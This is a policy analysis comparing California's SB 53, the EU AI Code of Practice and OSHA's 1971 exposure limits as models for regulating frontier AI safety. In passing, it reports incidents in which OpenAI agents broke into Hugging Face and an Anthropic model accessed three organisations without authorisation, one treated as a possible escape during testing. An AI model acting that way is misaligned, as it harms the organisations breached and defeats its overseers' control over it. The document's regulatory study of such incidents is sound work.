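The American Enterprise Institute had already argued in October that AI develops too quickly for detailed rules to keep up, so lawmakers should begin by requiring companies to disclose what they are doing. The exposure limits support that concern, since the law kept many figures long after the evidence had changed. But the breach also revealed a weakness in the transparency rules, because California can hardly learn from incidents that companies do not have to report.

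The Carnegie Endowment's November report on putting SB 53 into practice, by Ziosi and many co-authors, warns that policymakers may entrench ineffective rules if they act too early, or leave society exposed to serious risks if they wait. It defends SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for later policy, and argues that the law "will not, and should not, be the final chapter". It calls on California to make sure that it receives enough information about serious incidents, strengthen independent assessment and prepare for recursive self-improvement.

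The Carnegie report also expects California's early decisions to influence how the state manages AI risks for years. These include which companies the rules cover, how detailed frameworks must be and how officials sort incident reports. If that is right, administrative habit could entrench parts of the system even while legislators keep debating the statute. The report discloses that several contributors have since moved to organisations with a stake in those decisions, including Anthropic, OpenAI and the Office of Emergency Services.

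The next step depends largely on Xavier Becerra, California's governor-elect, who has promised to work with the legislature from January on standards, independent verification, full incident reporting and shutdown powers. He said that companies "do not get to grade their own safety", though the law as it stood in December still largely allowed them to assess it themselves.

Khanna told Mission Local that AI regulation belongs at the federal level, and Barmann reported in November that OpenAI and Anthropic supported a comprehensive bill before Congress. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) reports that by 4 December members of Congress had put forward three major proposals that would let the government block dangerous models without overriding stronger state laws, but none had become law.

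## The EU Code of Practice: independent drafters and developer-set risk tiers

In the European Union, the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice and developers' safety frameworks spell out what the AI Act's safety duties mean in practice. The Code describes how developers should manage severe risks. Independent experts wrote it, though companies influenced it. Each developer that signs the Code then writes its own framework, in which it decides which capabilities count as dangerous and how much risk is acceptable.

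The Code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety chapter applies only to models with "systemic risk", the AI Act's term for large-scale dangers specific to the most capable models. The act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in California's SB 53.

### Who drafted the Code

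The European Commission, the EU's executive, appointed the drafters. Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025) gives their number as 13. The title page of Samwald, Bengio and colleagues' *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* lists nine of them. Matthias Samwald, Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake were the chairs, and each had two vice-chairs.

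The nine wrote several drafts over nine months, taking comments from developers, civil society groups and other experts. The AI Act set a deadline of 2 May 2025 for codes of practice, according to Holistic AI's copy of *Article 56*. The Commission published the Code on 10 July, more than two months late, as Agence Europe's *‘General-Purpose AI Code of Practice’ unveiled in extremis by European Commission* noted.

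Developers had a stronger position in this process than other outsiders. Under Article 56, the AI Office may invite developers "to participate in the drawing-up" of a code, while civil society groups and academics "may support the process". The AI Office is the part of the Commission that enforces the rules on these models. In April 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that monitor corporate lobbying, complained that developers had privileged access, including dedicated workshops with the chairs.

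The Commission openly acknowledged the industry's role. When it published the Code, its technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, called it "co-designed by AI stakeholders" and "aligned with their needs", according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Virkkunen was urging companies to sign at the time, so her remark is weak evidence of who prevailed on any particular point. Companies' access to the chairs doesn't prove that they influenced the text. Showing that would require comparing successive drafts with what the companies had asked for.

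The chairs and vice-chairs published their own statement with the final text, which the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces. They asked the Commission for better channels for whistleblowers and far more enforcement staff, which are not typical industry requests. They also wanted the safety duties to cover only about 5 to 15 companies, as they had assumed when drafting the chapter, and warned that hundreds of models could pass the computing threshold within a few years.

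### How a developer decides whether to proceed

A company that signs the safety chapter commits to writing a "state-of-the-art" framework and following it. It must finish the framework at least two weeks before it puts a model on the EU market, and give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of finishing it.

Every signatory has to assess the four risks that OpenAI's framework also covers: loss of human control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

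The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists the same four dangers, along with threats to fundamental rights, among those that developers must address. Developers must also look for other systemic risks that their models might pose.

For each risk, the company works out how the harm could happen, tests the model and estimates the probability and severity. The estimate can be a number or a label such as "moderate".

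The company then sorts models into risk tiers that it defines itself. Under the Code, the tiers must be measurable, they must describe what a model can do, and they must include at least one that the model has not yet reached. The company must use tiers for the four mandatory risks, but it may use another test for an additional risk it has identified if tiers are unsuitable.

The Code gives no figure for acceptable risk. The company must explain how it will use its tiers to judge whether a risk is acceptable and why its method is good enough. It must also leave a safety margin, because tests can miss abilities, models can improve after testing and users can get around safeguards.

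The company in the SB 53 example has a limit of 60 out of 100 bioweapon tasks for a model. If earlier tests missed up to ten tasks that a model could do, the company might leave a margin of ten tasks and act at a score of 50. But the Code requires only an "appropriate" margin, so the company chooses the size of the margin as well as the limit.

A signatory may proceed with developing, selling or using a model only if it has judged the risks acceptable. Otherwise it must reduce the risks and reassess them, and where necessary withhold the model, restrict access or recall it. California's SB 53 has no comparable rule, and a company must stop only if its own framework requires it to.

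### OpenAI's tiers as an example

OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026 is the public summary of the framework the company keeps under the Code. Shortly before enforcement began that August, OpenAI also explained how its safety work fits the Code (Daws, 2026, *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code*).

The framework has three tiers for cyberattacks. The top tier nearly repeats the Critical threshold in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which a model meets if it can exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. This describes a capability, as the Code requires, but it is less clearly measurable, because OpenAI would still have to decide how many systems are "many" and which are well defended.

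OpenAI concluded in September that its model Astra had met the Critical threshold, so Astra seems to have reached the highest of the three cyber tiers. If so, OpenAI would have to define a fourth tier and describe the safeguards for it, because the Code requires at least one tier that the model has not reached.

The Code requires tiers for four risks, including manipulation. OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation exploratory and sets no tiers for it in the public document. The full version that the AI Office receives may include them. If it does not, OpenAI's framework appears to fall short of the Code.

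OpenAI also promises not to deploy a model while the remaining risk is above acceptable levels. The Code's rule is broader because it covers development as well. If OpenAI judged a model's risks unacceptable halfway through training, it would have to reduce them before continuing, even if it postponed the release. OpenAI still makes that judgement itself, using its own tiers.

### What the AI Office gets to see

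Before a model goes on sale, the company must send the AI Office a report that justifies the decision to proceed and describes the conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. The report must include all test results relevant to the risks, and at least five randomly chosen examples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test. The company can redact the report only on the basis of national security law. For its most capable models, it normally has to update the report at least every six months.

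EU officials can read the samples and judge whether the company scored a test fairly, but California officials can't because they receive only summaries.

The Code also strengthens the position of outside evaluators. Companies must normally involve independent evaluators before release or explain why they have not. After release, they must give an adequate number of evaluators free access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model is similar to or safer than one already shown to be safe. A company may not retaliate against evaluators who follow certain rules, and it usually cannot delay their findings by more than 30 business days. But the company sets the criteria for choosing these evaluators.

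Serious incidents have short reporting deadlines, counted from when the company learns that its model was involved:

| Incident | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including cyberattacks and the theft of model weights | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights | 15 days |

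Under the Code, a cybersecurity breach is reportable even if nobody is hurt. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, California officials decided that SB 53 did not require a report. OpenAI did notify the EU under the AI Act, according to a headline linked in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

### Changing a framework under the Code

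Signatories may rewrite their frameworks without asking permission, but under tighter conditions than in California. Once a model is on the market, they must review the framework at least every 12 months, and sooner if they have reason to think it is no longer adequate, for example after a serious incident or near miss. The review covers whether the framework suits the company's current and expected models and whether the company has followed it. The company must record any lapses and the reason for each.

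After any change, the company logs what it changed and why, and shows the AI Office the new version within five business days.

SB 53 lets the company with the 60-task limit raise it to 80 if it publishes the change and its reasons. A signatory of the Code could also choose 80, but it would have to explain why the new limit still kept the risk acceptable, and its framework would have to be at least state of the art. If the AI Office disagreed, it could use its legal powers.

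It is uncertain how much the "state of the art" requirement restrains companies. It works well where experts agree on a best method, as they do for much of ordinary cybersecurity, but there is no agreed method for deciding how capable a model may become before its developer should stop. If all the leading companies relaxed their thresholds together, each could cite the others' thresholds as evidence that its own were state of the art. An AI Office with strong technical staff could use independent research to resist that argument, but an office without such staff would struggle to.

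### Binding duties and a voluntary code

Article 55 of the AI Act requires the developer of a model with systemic risk to test it using state-of-the-art methods, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against cyberattack. These duties are binding whether or not the developer signs the Code of Practice.

Following the Code is a recognised way to comply with those duties, though the Code states that adherence is not "conclusive evidence of compliance". A company that does not sign has to satisfy the Commission in some other adequate way.

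An earlier version of Article 56, which appears in the Future of Life Institute's copy of the act, let the Commission go further. It could approve a code through an implementing act, a binding measure to carry out existing law, and give the code "general validity" across the EU. That would have been the nearest European equivalent to what OSHA did in 1971.

The EU removed this power in the Digital Omnibus, an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026. According to its recitals, codes of practice have "limited legal effect" and give companies no presumption that they comply, so formal approval was not strictly necessary. The Commission must now assess whether a code covers the duties in the act, taking "utmost account" of the opinion of a board of member states, and publish its conclusion. Both the Commission and the board had already judged the Code adequate in August 2025.

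Article 55 still refers to an "approved code of practice" after the amendment, as Holistic AI's *Article 55* confirms. The sensible reading, which the recitals support, is that a code assessed as adequate now counts as approved.

The Commission kept one stronger power, to write binding common rules of its own if the AI Office finds a code inadequate. Article 56 is unclear about whether the Commission can do this only after the first assessment or also when an adequate code later becomes outdated.

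The Code is also meant to be provisional. Companies may rely on it "until a harmonised standard is published", which is a technical document that a European standards body adopts at the Commission's request. A company that follows a harmonised standard gets a presumption of conformity, meaning the authorities must treat it as compliant on the points the standard covers unless they can show otherwise.

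No such standard seems to have replaced the Code yet. In December 2026 Mätzler, whose firm represents AI companies before the regulator, wrote in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office expected companies to have signed the Code or to be complying with its three chapters in another way. Late standards were one reason legislators postponed the AI Act's separate rules on high-risk uses of AI, some by 16 months and others by a year.

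### Who signed and who did not

| Position | Companies |
|---|---|
| Signed the whole Code | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and 14 others |
| Signed only the safety chapter | xAI |
| Declined | Meta |
| Have not signed | Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek |

The first two rows come from the European Commission's list of signatories as it stood in September 2026. The 14 others are AI Studio Delta, Aleph Alpha, Almawave, Black Forest Labs, Bria AI, Cohere, Domyn, Dweve, Fastweb, LINAGORA, Open Hippo, Pleias, ServiceNow and WRITER. The list was longer at first. Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025) reported that it had about 26 names on the opening day and that Meta had already refused to sign. The information on the missing Chinese companies comes from the Wikipedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, which describes the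 position in early 2026.

Most of the leading American developers signed the code, which matters more for safety than the number of signatories. Many signatories probably don't make models with systemic risk, and companies without such models have almost no obligations under the safety chapter.

xAI's choice is unusual. It accepted the safety chapter, which is by far the most demanding of the three, and rejected those on transparency and copyright. It has to show by other means that it meets the duties those two chapters cover.

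The European Commission said it would focus on whether signatories follow the Code, and presented this as more predictable and less work for them. Meta, which did not sign, has to persuade officials that its own methods meet Article 55. Its procedures may end up similar, but it cannot rely on the Code to show that they are adequate.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand information, test models itself, require safeguards and have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled. According to WSGR Data Advisor (2026), a law firm's publication, the Commission can also fine a company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum is €300 million, while California can seek at most $1 million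 per violation under SB 53.

In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the European Commission calls technical discussions with companies its "first tool of choice" and keeps its formal powers for cases where those discussions are not enough.

The AI Office used those powers within weeks. Mätzler reports that it sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Virkkunen confirmed the requests to Euractiv that week without naming the recipients. Some developers of the most advanced models had to explain how they protect their models from theft by people or by AI, how much access they give outside evaluators and how they monitor use after release. The Commission also asked more than 30 companies about copyright. A company that ignores a request gets a second one and can then face a fine.

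Euronews reported in October that OpenAI and Anthropic were among the recipients of the AI Office's questions. According to its report, as relayed in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), the questions concern the Hugging Face breach and an Anthropic model's unauthorised access to three organisations. The AI Office had reportedly found that the documents the companies volunteered were insufficient.

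Legal experts disagree about whether the AI Act covers these incidents. The act's definition of a general-purpose AI model, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55*, excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. A company could therefore argue that the act doesn't cover an unreleased model that escapes during testing. The Commission could answer that the act's Article 55 explicitly covers risks from a model's development. The Code is clearer, because signatories accept duties "along the entire model lifecycle", including before release. But the Code is voluntary, and any fine must be based on the act.

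The AI Office may not have enough staff to press such questions. In June, Agence Europe reported that 40 of the office's 140 employees worked on AI safety. The Code's chairs had called for 100 in the safety unit and 200 for the AI Act overall. In October, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) described criticism of the pace and resources of enforcement. The enforcement against developers highlighted in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* in late November still consisted of questions.

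### Interpretation instead of revision

The drafters wanted the Code reviewed regularly, for instance every two years, with emergency updates in rare cases. The AI Act sets no date and only requires the AI Office to encourage a review "as appropriate", particularly when new standards emerge. By early December 2026, there was no public sign that a revision had begun.

The Commission has been clarifying the existing text instead. On 28 October it published a study, the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), on how to interpret Commitment 8. This is the part of the Code about who inside a company is responsible for managing systemic risk. It divides the work into four roles:

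- overseeing how the company manages risk
- owning the risks, which includes managing them day to day and responding to incidents
- supporting and monitoring the people who do so
- assuring the board that the system works

The study analyses the wording, context and purpose of the commitment, compares it with practice in other safety-critical industries and ends with a checklist for companies.

The details matter because companies could easily satisfy the commitment only on paper. The Code presumes that a company has allocated the roles properly if, among other things, the executive who monitors risk is not also in charge of research or products. A company may organise itself differently, but officials then need a basis for deciding whether its arrangement is good enough. The checklist could provide one, although its recommendations do not change the Code.

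The European Commission's AI Office has also published *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, a workshop report on the qualifications and independence of outside testers. Officials can use documents like these to adapt the Code to new circumstances without reopening negotiations with every company and interest group, which leaves both companies and their critics with less say in the result.

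### What could freeze

| Document | Who writes it | What prompts a change | Legal effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| A developer's framework, including its tiers | The company | A review at least once a year, or sooner after events such as serious incidents | Part of how a signatory shows compliance |
| The Code | Independent experts appointed by the Commission | A review "as appropriate" | Helps to show compliance, but gives no presumption |
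| A harmonised standard | A European standards body | A decision to revise it | Presumption of conformity on the points it covers |

The tiers are the least likely to become fixed. A company has to review them every year and must add a new tier when a model reaches the highest existing one. The danger is that the company will set the tiers too high or loosen them, and the only check on this is the AI Office's judgement.

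The Code's text could stay the same for longer. It took 13 experts nine months to write, and nobody has a deadline for replacing it. But most of it describes goals and procedures, so it has fewer details that can become outdated. Signatories also agree to interpret it in light of its purpose, which gives officials some room to apply it to dangers the drafters did not foresee.

The list of four mandatory risks is more likely to become outdated. If a fifth risk became serious, a company would have to assess it only if its own search identified it as systemic. The Code could preserve a 2025 view of which AI risks matter, much as OSHA's 1971 limits preserved a late-1960s view of which injuries mattered.

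Harmonised standards are the most likely to stay unchanged as tests improve. They would carry more legal weight than the Code and would probably specify tests in much more detail. European standards bodies are private associations, and company employees do much of the technical work on their committees. If a standard named a particular test for dangerous biological knowledge, a developer could keep using that test and retain the presumption of conformity even after researchers had found a better one. The Commission could ask for a revision, but the standards body would have to write it.

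A standard could instead require companies to use the best available test, with criteria for choosing it, or set a date by which the standards body must review the standard. A narrow standard, such as one on cybersecurity, would give no presumption about a company's risk tiers. Precise tests would also make it easier to catch a company that had done too little, which is difficult when the company has promised only "appropriate" safeguards.

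## How far the exposure-limit precedent fits the AI rules

Writers on AI regulation usually look to aviation, medicines or nuclear power for precedents. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) points out that many industries got rigorous outside oversight only after serious incidents. The United States made approval of new medicines compulsory after the sulfanilamide disaster of 1937 killed more than 100 people, and tightened aviation standards after accidents such as the Grand Canyon crash of 1956. Nobody seems to have published a detailed comparison of AI safety frameworks with workplace exposure limits, so other writers have not yet tested the one that follows.

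Exposure limits bear on the popular idea that voluntary AI commitments could serve as prototypes for regulation, an argument that *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) credits to Karnofsky. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) likewise expected voluntary schemes to help build the infrastructure for formal rules, though it said self-regulation alone would probably not be enough. OSHA turned such a prototype into law in 1971, when it adopted industry-written exposure limits, and it has never revised most of them.

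### The six points

| | Exposure limits of 1971 | SB 53 | EU Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who wrote the content | Mostly a private committee of officials, academics and consultants | Each developer | Independent experts wrote the Code; each developer writes its own risk tiers |
| Who held the evidence | Mostly companies | Mostly developers | Mostly developers, but regulators see more of it |
| What the law fixed | About 400 limits | A duty to write a plan and follow it | Broad safety duties, which the Code helps companies meet |
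| Who can change the limits or thresholds | OSHA, through a full rulemaking | The developer, if it publishes its reasons | The developer, but the AI Office can object |
| Whether outsiders can measure a breach | Yes, by sampling the air | Only if the developer made a precise promise | Sometimes; many duties depend on what is "appropriate" |
| Effect on lawsuits and stricter rules | No immunity; blocks stricter limits in some states | No immunity; blocks new local rules | No proof of compliance; the AI Act leaves little room for national rules |

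The cases are most alike in that companies held the evidence. In the 1960s, ACGIH's committee invited companies to send health data through an anonymous repository. According to Castleman and Ziem, it received little or nothing of value, and company doctors had worried from the start that lawyers could subpoena the documents in damage suits. AI developers have similar reasons to withhold data. But ACGIH could only ask for data, whereas California and the EU can legally require developers to provide some of theirs.

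Who wrote the exposure limits matters less than it first appears. A list written entirely by government scientists would also have become outdated, because OSHA could not easily replace its limits. The asbestos limit came from a government survey, and that did not make it safer.

The biggest differences are in what the law fixed and who can change it.

### A limit for the air and a plan for the company

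Coglianese and Lazer (2003), in *Management-Based Regulation*, divide regulation into three types. A technology standard tells a company what equipment or methods to use. A performance standard sets a result and lets the company choose how to reach it. They give limits on workers' chemical exposure as an example. Management-based regulation requires a company to plan how it will control its risks, and often to carry out the plan. SB 53's requirement that a developer write and follow its own plan belongs to this third type.

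They suggest that a regulator check two conditions before choosing. If it can measure the result cheaply, a performance standard can work. If the companies are similar and their technology changes slowly, the regulator can work out which equipment to require. Management-based regulation makes most sense when neither condition holds.

Chemical exposure passes the first test because an inspector can sample the air, but catastrophic AI risk fails it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), safety frameworks typically do not use explicit numerical risk thresholds, unlike risk management in aviation or nuclear power.

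*Leashes, not guardrails* (Coglianese and Crum, 2025) applies this reasoning to AI. It argues that AI is too varied and changes too fast for regulators to prescribe fixed designs or uniform tests, so the law should require companies to manage their own risks under continuing human oversight. It would still allow specific rules for well-understood problems, such as how a chatbot must respond to a request for help with self-harm.

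Their argument is stronger for AI as a whole than for frontier developers. They are writing about everything from film recommendations to self-driving cars, while the drafters of the EU Code expected its safety duties to cover about 5 to 15 companies. OSHA's rule on preventing chemical accidents, one of the main examples in Coglianese and Lazer, covered more than 25,000 facilities. No agency could study that many plans closely in advance, but a competent AI regulator could study 15 and approve each one before it took effect, as Canada does for fish processors. The number of companies is therefore not a good reason to avoid fixed rules for frontier developers, though the speed of change still is.

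### Limits that stay put and thresholds that drift

OSHA's exposure limits stayed the same while the evidence changed. AI developers, by contrast, can change their thresholds at any time, so competitive pressure could move them in the developers' favour. Customers, employees and regulators may push the other way, and the 2026 revisions went in both directions.

Drift is also harder to detect in the AI rules. Anyone could compare OSHA's limits with ACGIH's current list to see how far the limits had fallen behind. AI has no equivalent list, so an outsider has to compare successive versions of each company's framework, decide whether a reworded promise is weaker, and guess how the company will apply it.

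Other parts of the AI rules could stay fixed while the technology changes, most clearly SB 53's computing threshold of 10^26 operations. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* warns that the efficiency of training algorithms often doubles every 16 months. At that rate, it doubles three times in four years, so a model that first took 10^26 operations could be matched with an eighth as many, or 1.25 × 10^25, which is well below the threshold. The largest new models would probably still exceed it, but the law would miss smaller ones as capable as those it originally covered.

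Definitions can become fixed in law in the same way, including the definition of a critical safety incident, which state officials said did not cover the Hugging Face breach.

The reliance on self-written plans may be the part of the AI rules that lasts longest. The Carnegie report that Ziosi co-wrote describes SB 53 as relying on companies to design appropriate practices and on government bodies to verify their claims. Even if the verification stays weak, people could get used to the paperwork. Companies would hire staff to produce it, state officials would learn to process it, and other states would copy the system, as two already have. Reason Foundation, which broadly supports the law, worries that the quarterly risk summaries could become a formality because companies must file them even when nothing has changed.

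California's proposals of November 2026 for state-set standards suggest that this has not happened yet. The exposure limits also looked temporary at first.

### If California had copied OpenAI's rules in 2023

OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, rated models low, medium, high or critical in four areas, including persuasion. OpenAI could release a model only if its rating with safeguards in place was medium or lower, and could develop it further only if that rating was high or lower.

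Suppose California had made this text binding on every large developer from January 2024 by fixed adoption, the method OSHA used in 1971.

The law would have kept some protections in force after OpenAI dropped them. The company removed persuasion from its tracked areas in 2025, but the law would still have required a rating for it. OpenAI also could not have rewritten the conditions for development and release. When Astra reached the critical level for cyberattacks in 2026, the company would have had to show that safeguards reduced the rating to high before continuing development, and to medium before release.

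But the thresholds would have aged differently from exposure limits. Researchers often found that chemicals caused harm at lower doses than they had thought, so fixed limits became too lax. AI models become more capable, so each year more of them would cross a fixed capability threshold. If the safeguards could not keep up, the 2023 text might eventually have banned most new frontier models, including some that newer methods could show to be safe enough. California would then have had to amend the law, enforce the ban or tolerate generous ratings. Tolerating generous ratings would have been easiest, since OpenAI and its competitors would still have rated their own models.

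The copied text would therefore have bound companies less tightly than it seemed to, because a "high" rating depends on which tests a company chooses and how it interprets them. Fixed adoption would have stopped OpenAI from deleting its promises, but OpenAI could still have interpreted them more loosely.

Rolling adoption would have avoided the outdated text, but it would have let OpenAI change the law for all its competitors. US federal agencies generally cannot use this method, because they must approve each edition of a private standard before incorporating it into a regulation.

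Castleman and Ziem name 14 countries, mostly European, where the TLVs were very influential. A government that copies a private list can still keep it up to date, as West Germany and California did. Copying did the most lasting damage where nobody was required to review the limits regularly.

### Whether own-plan duties reduce harm

Even if requiring companies to write their own plans suits AI in theory, a company may write a cursory one. Coglianese and Lazer model the company's decision in two stages. The company first decides whether to study its risks, at a cost of C. It then learns M, what it would gain or lose by acting on the results. Before the study, it knows only the expected value, E(M). Without regulation, it will do the study if E(M) is greater than C.

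In their example, a study has a 10% chance of finding a change that saves the company $1 million, so E(M) is $100,000. The company will do the study if it costs less than that. Now add a 10% chance that the study reveals a problem the regulator will force the company to fix, at a cost of $2 million:

E(M) = (0.1 × $1 million) − (0.1 × $2 million) = −$100,000

The company is now better off not doing the study, unless the penalty for failing to plan exceeds its cost plus $100,000. A developer that tests a model thoroughly for dangerous capabilities faces the same problem, because a worrying result may delay the release.

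SB 53 requires firms both to write a plan and to follow it. Coglianese and Lazer consider this kind of duty the most demanding for regulators, who must be able to judge the quality of the plan as well as compliance with it. Regulators who can't judge a plan's quality should expect plans that "minimize the firms' costs rather than maximize net societal benefits".

American food safety rules introduced in the 1990s require meat and fish processors to identify the points where contamination could occur, set their own limits for each point and record whether they stay within them. In 2000 and 2001, the Department of Agriculture reviewed 47 meat and poultry plants in depth. It found significant violations at 44 and incomplete hazard analyses at 42. Government inspectors were already present at these plants, but they could check only whether a plant followed its safety plan because they lacked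 the expertise to judge the plan itself.

Contamination fell anyway. The department found Salmonella in roughly 10% to 60% fewer samples than before, depending on the type of meat, and illnesses from seven major foodborne bacteria fell by 23% between 1996 and 2001. The plans may not explain the whole decline, because the department also set its own numerical standards for Salmonella and E. coli. Combining self-written plans with government standards may be a better model for AI than using the plans alone.

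Stronger evidence comes from laws that required factories to plan how they would reduce toxic pollution. *Are management-based regulations effective?* (Bennear, 2007) used data on about 31,000 plants to compare those in 14 states that adopted such laws in the 1990s with those elsewhere. Toxic releases fell more at the plants subject to the laws. The comparison helps separate the laws' effect from a general decline in pollution.

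However, the plants reported their own releases. *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior* found that monitoring could raise or lower reported releases, depending on whether regulators could verify the reports. AI developers' test results have the same weakness if nobody else repeats the tests.

Companies also had a financial reason to carry out pollution plans, because cutting waste often saves money. Massachusetts required companies only to write the plans, but about 80% of surveyed facilities reported completing at least some of the projects they had identified. An AI developer that discovers a dangerous capability is less likely to find a profitable way to deal with it.

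It would also be hard to tell whether SB 53 was working. The National Academies, which advise the US government, have noted a similar difficulty with catastrophic risk in other high-hazard industries. If a law halved the yearly chance of an AI catastrophe from 2% to 1%, the chance of ten years without one would rise only from about 82% to 90%. A decade without a catastrophe would therefore be little evidence of whether the law had helped.

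In *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance*, Coglianese and Nash conclude that such strategies can produce good results but are unlikely to be reliable enough to serve as "the mainstay" of environmental protection. Their conclusion is a reasonable reading of the evidence and a warning to California, whose AI rules currently rely mainly on the company's own plan.

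### Mendeloff's warning about strict rules

Replacing company plans with strict state standards could leave more risks unregulated. In *Does Overregulation Cause Underregulation?* (1981), the policy analyst John Mendeloff argued that OSHA regulated so few chemicals partly because it regulated each one so strictly. The agency typically sought the toughest limit that would survive in court. Such limits took more evidence and staff time to set, and they gave companies more reason to sue.

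Mendeloff compared issuing one standard a year that cuts exposure by 95% with issuing five a year that each cut it by 50%. Suppose each of five chemicals causes 100 deaths and deaths fall in proportion to exposure. The single strict standard prevents 95 deaths, while the five moderate ones prevent 250. The moderate standards would probably also cost less per death prevented, because the last reductions in exposure tend to be the most expensive.

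One piece of evidence for Mendeloff's argument was the 1977 standard for acrylonitrile, a chemical used to make plastics and fibres. The standard did not require companies to do everything technically possible, and it was the only major OSHA rule up to then that industry had not challenged in court. But Mendeloff acknowledged that the empirical case was much weaker than the theory. He also expected unions to object that strict rules would protect more people in the long run.

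Later events support only part of the argument. OSHA's 1989 update was close to what Mendeloff had recommended, but it failed in court, whereas the very strict 1974 vinyl chloride limit had survived. How much proof the law requires for each limit seems to matter at least as much as how strict the limit is.

AI legislation has followed a similar pattern so far. California's governor vetoed the stricter SB 1047 and signed SB 53. If the state now sets its own capability thresholds but has to prove each one as OSHA must, it may end up with a few strict thresholds for the best-studied risks and none for the rest. Mendeloff's argument therefore supports making state standards easy to issue and revise, but it does not justify leaving the thresholds to the companies.

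### The TLV as a defence in court

In lawsuits, companies treated the TLVs as a line between safe and dangerous exposure. Castleman and Ziem call this the "TLV defense". A manufacturer would tell the jury that it had not expected anyone to breathe more of its product than the TLV allowed, and that it had considered exposure within that limit safe. It could then argue that it could not have foreseen the harm. If exposure had stayed below the TLV, the manufacturer might also deny that its product had caused the illness.

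Some of these companies had their own internal exposure limits. Castleman and Ziem believe that fear of regulation and lawsuits discouraged the companies from publishing them. If a manufacturer's own limit was lower than the TLV, an injured worker would have had a strong reply to the TLV defence, but would first have had to find out about that limit.

AI developers may be able to use a similar defence. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) argues that voluntary AI standards already matter in negligence cases. Courts ask whether a company acted reasonably, so a developer could cite its compliance with a respected standard, such as the risk management framework from the US standards agency NIST. But if the whole industry is careless, a company cannot excuse itself merely by showing that it followed common practice.

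A developer's own framework would be a weaker legal defense than the TLVs, which came from an outside body. The EU Code would probably be a stronger one, because independent experts wrote it and the European Commission judged it adequate. A developer's framework could even help the person suing. A company that has published a threshold for cyberattacks can hardly claim that it never foresaw one, and breaking its own rule may look careless. California's attorney general has already accused OpenAI of failing to follow its internal policies.

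Complying with the exposure limits or SB 53 does not give a company immunity. The OSH Act leaves workers' existing rights to sue unchanged, and SB 53's duties add to those under other laws.

Federal exposure limits can prevent states from protecting workers better. Once OSHA regulates a substance, a state may enforce its own limit on it only if OSHA has approved the state's workplace safety programme. California has an approved programme, but in a state without one, private employers have to meet only the federal limit, even if state officials know it is outdated.

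SB 53 overrides new city and county rules on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk, but it cannot stop another state from passing a stricter law. Congress could override state safety standards. If it did so and also required companies to follow their own plans, developers could loosen the thresholds in those plans and no state could set a minimum.
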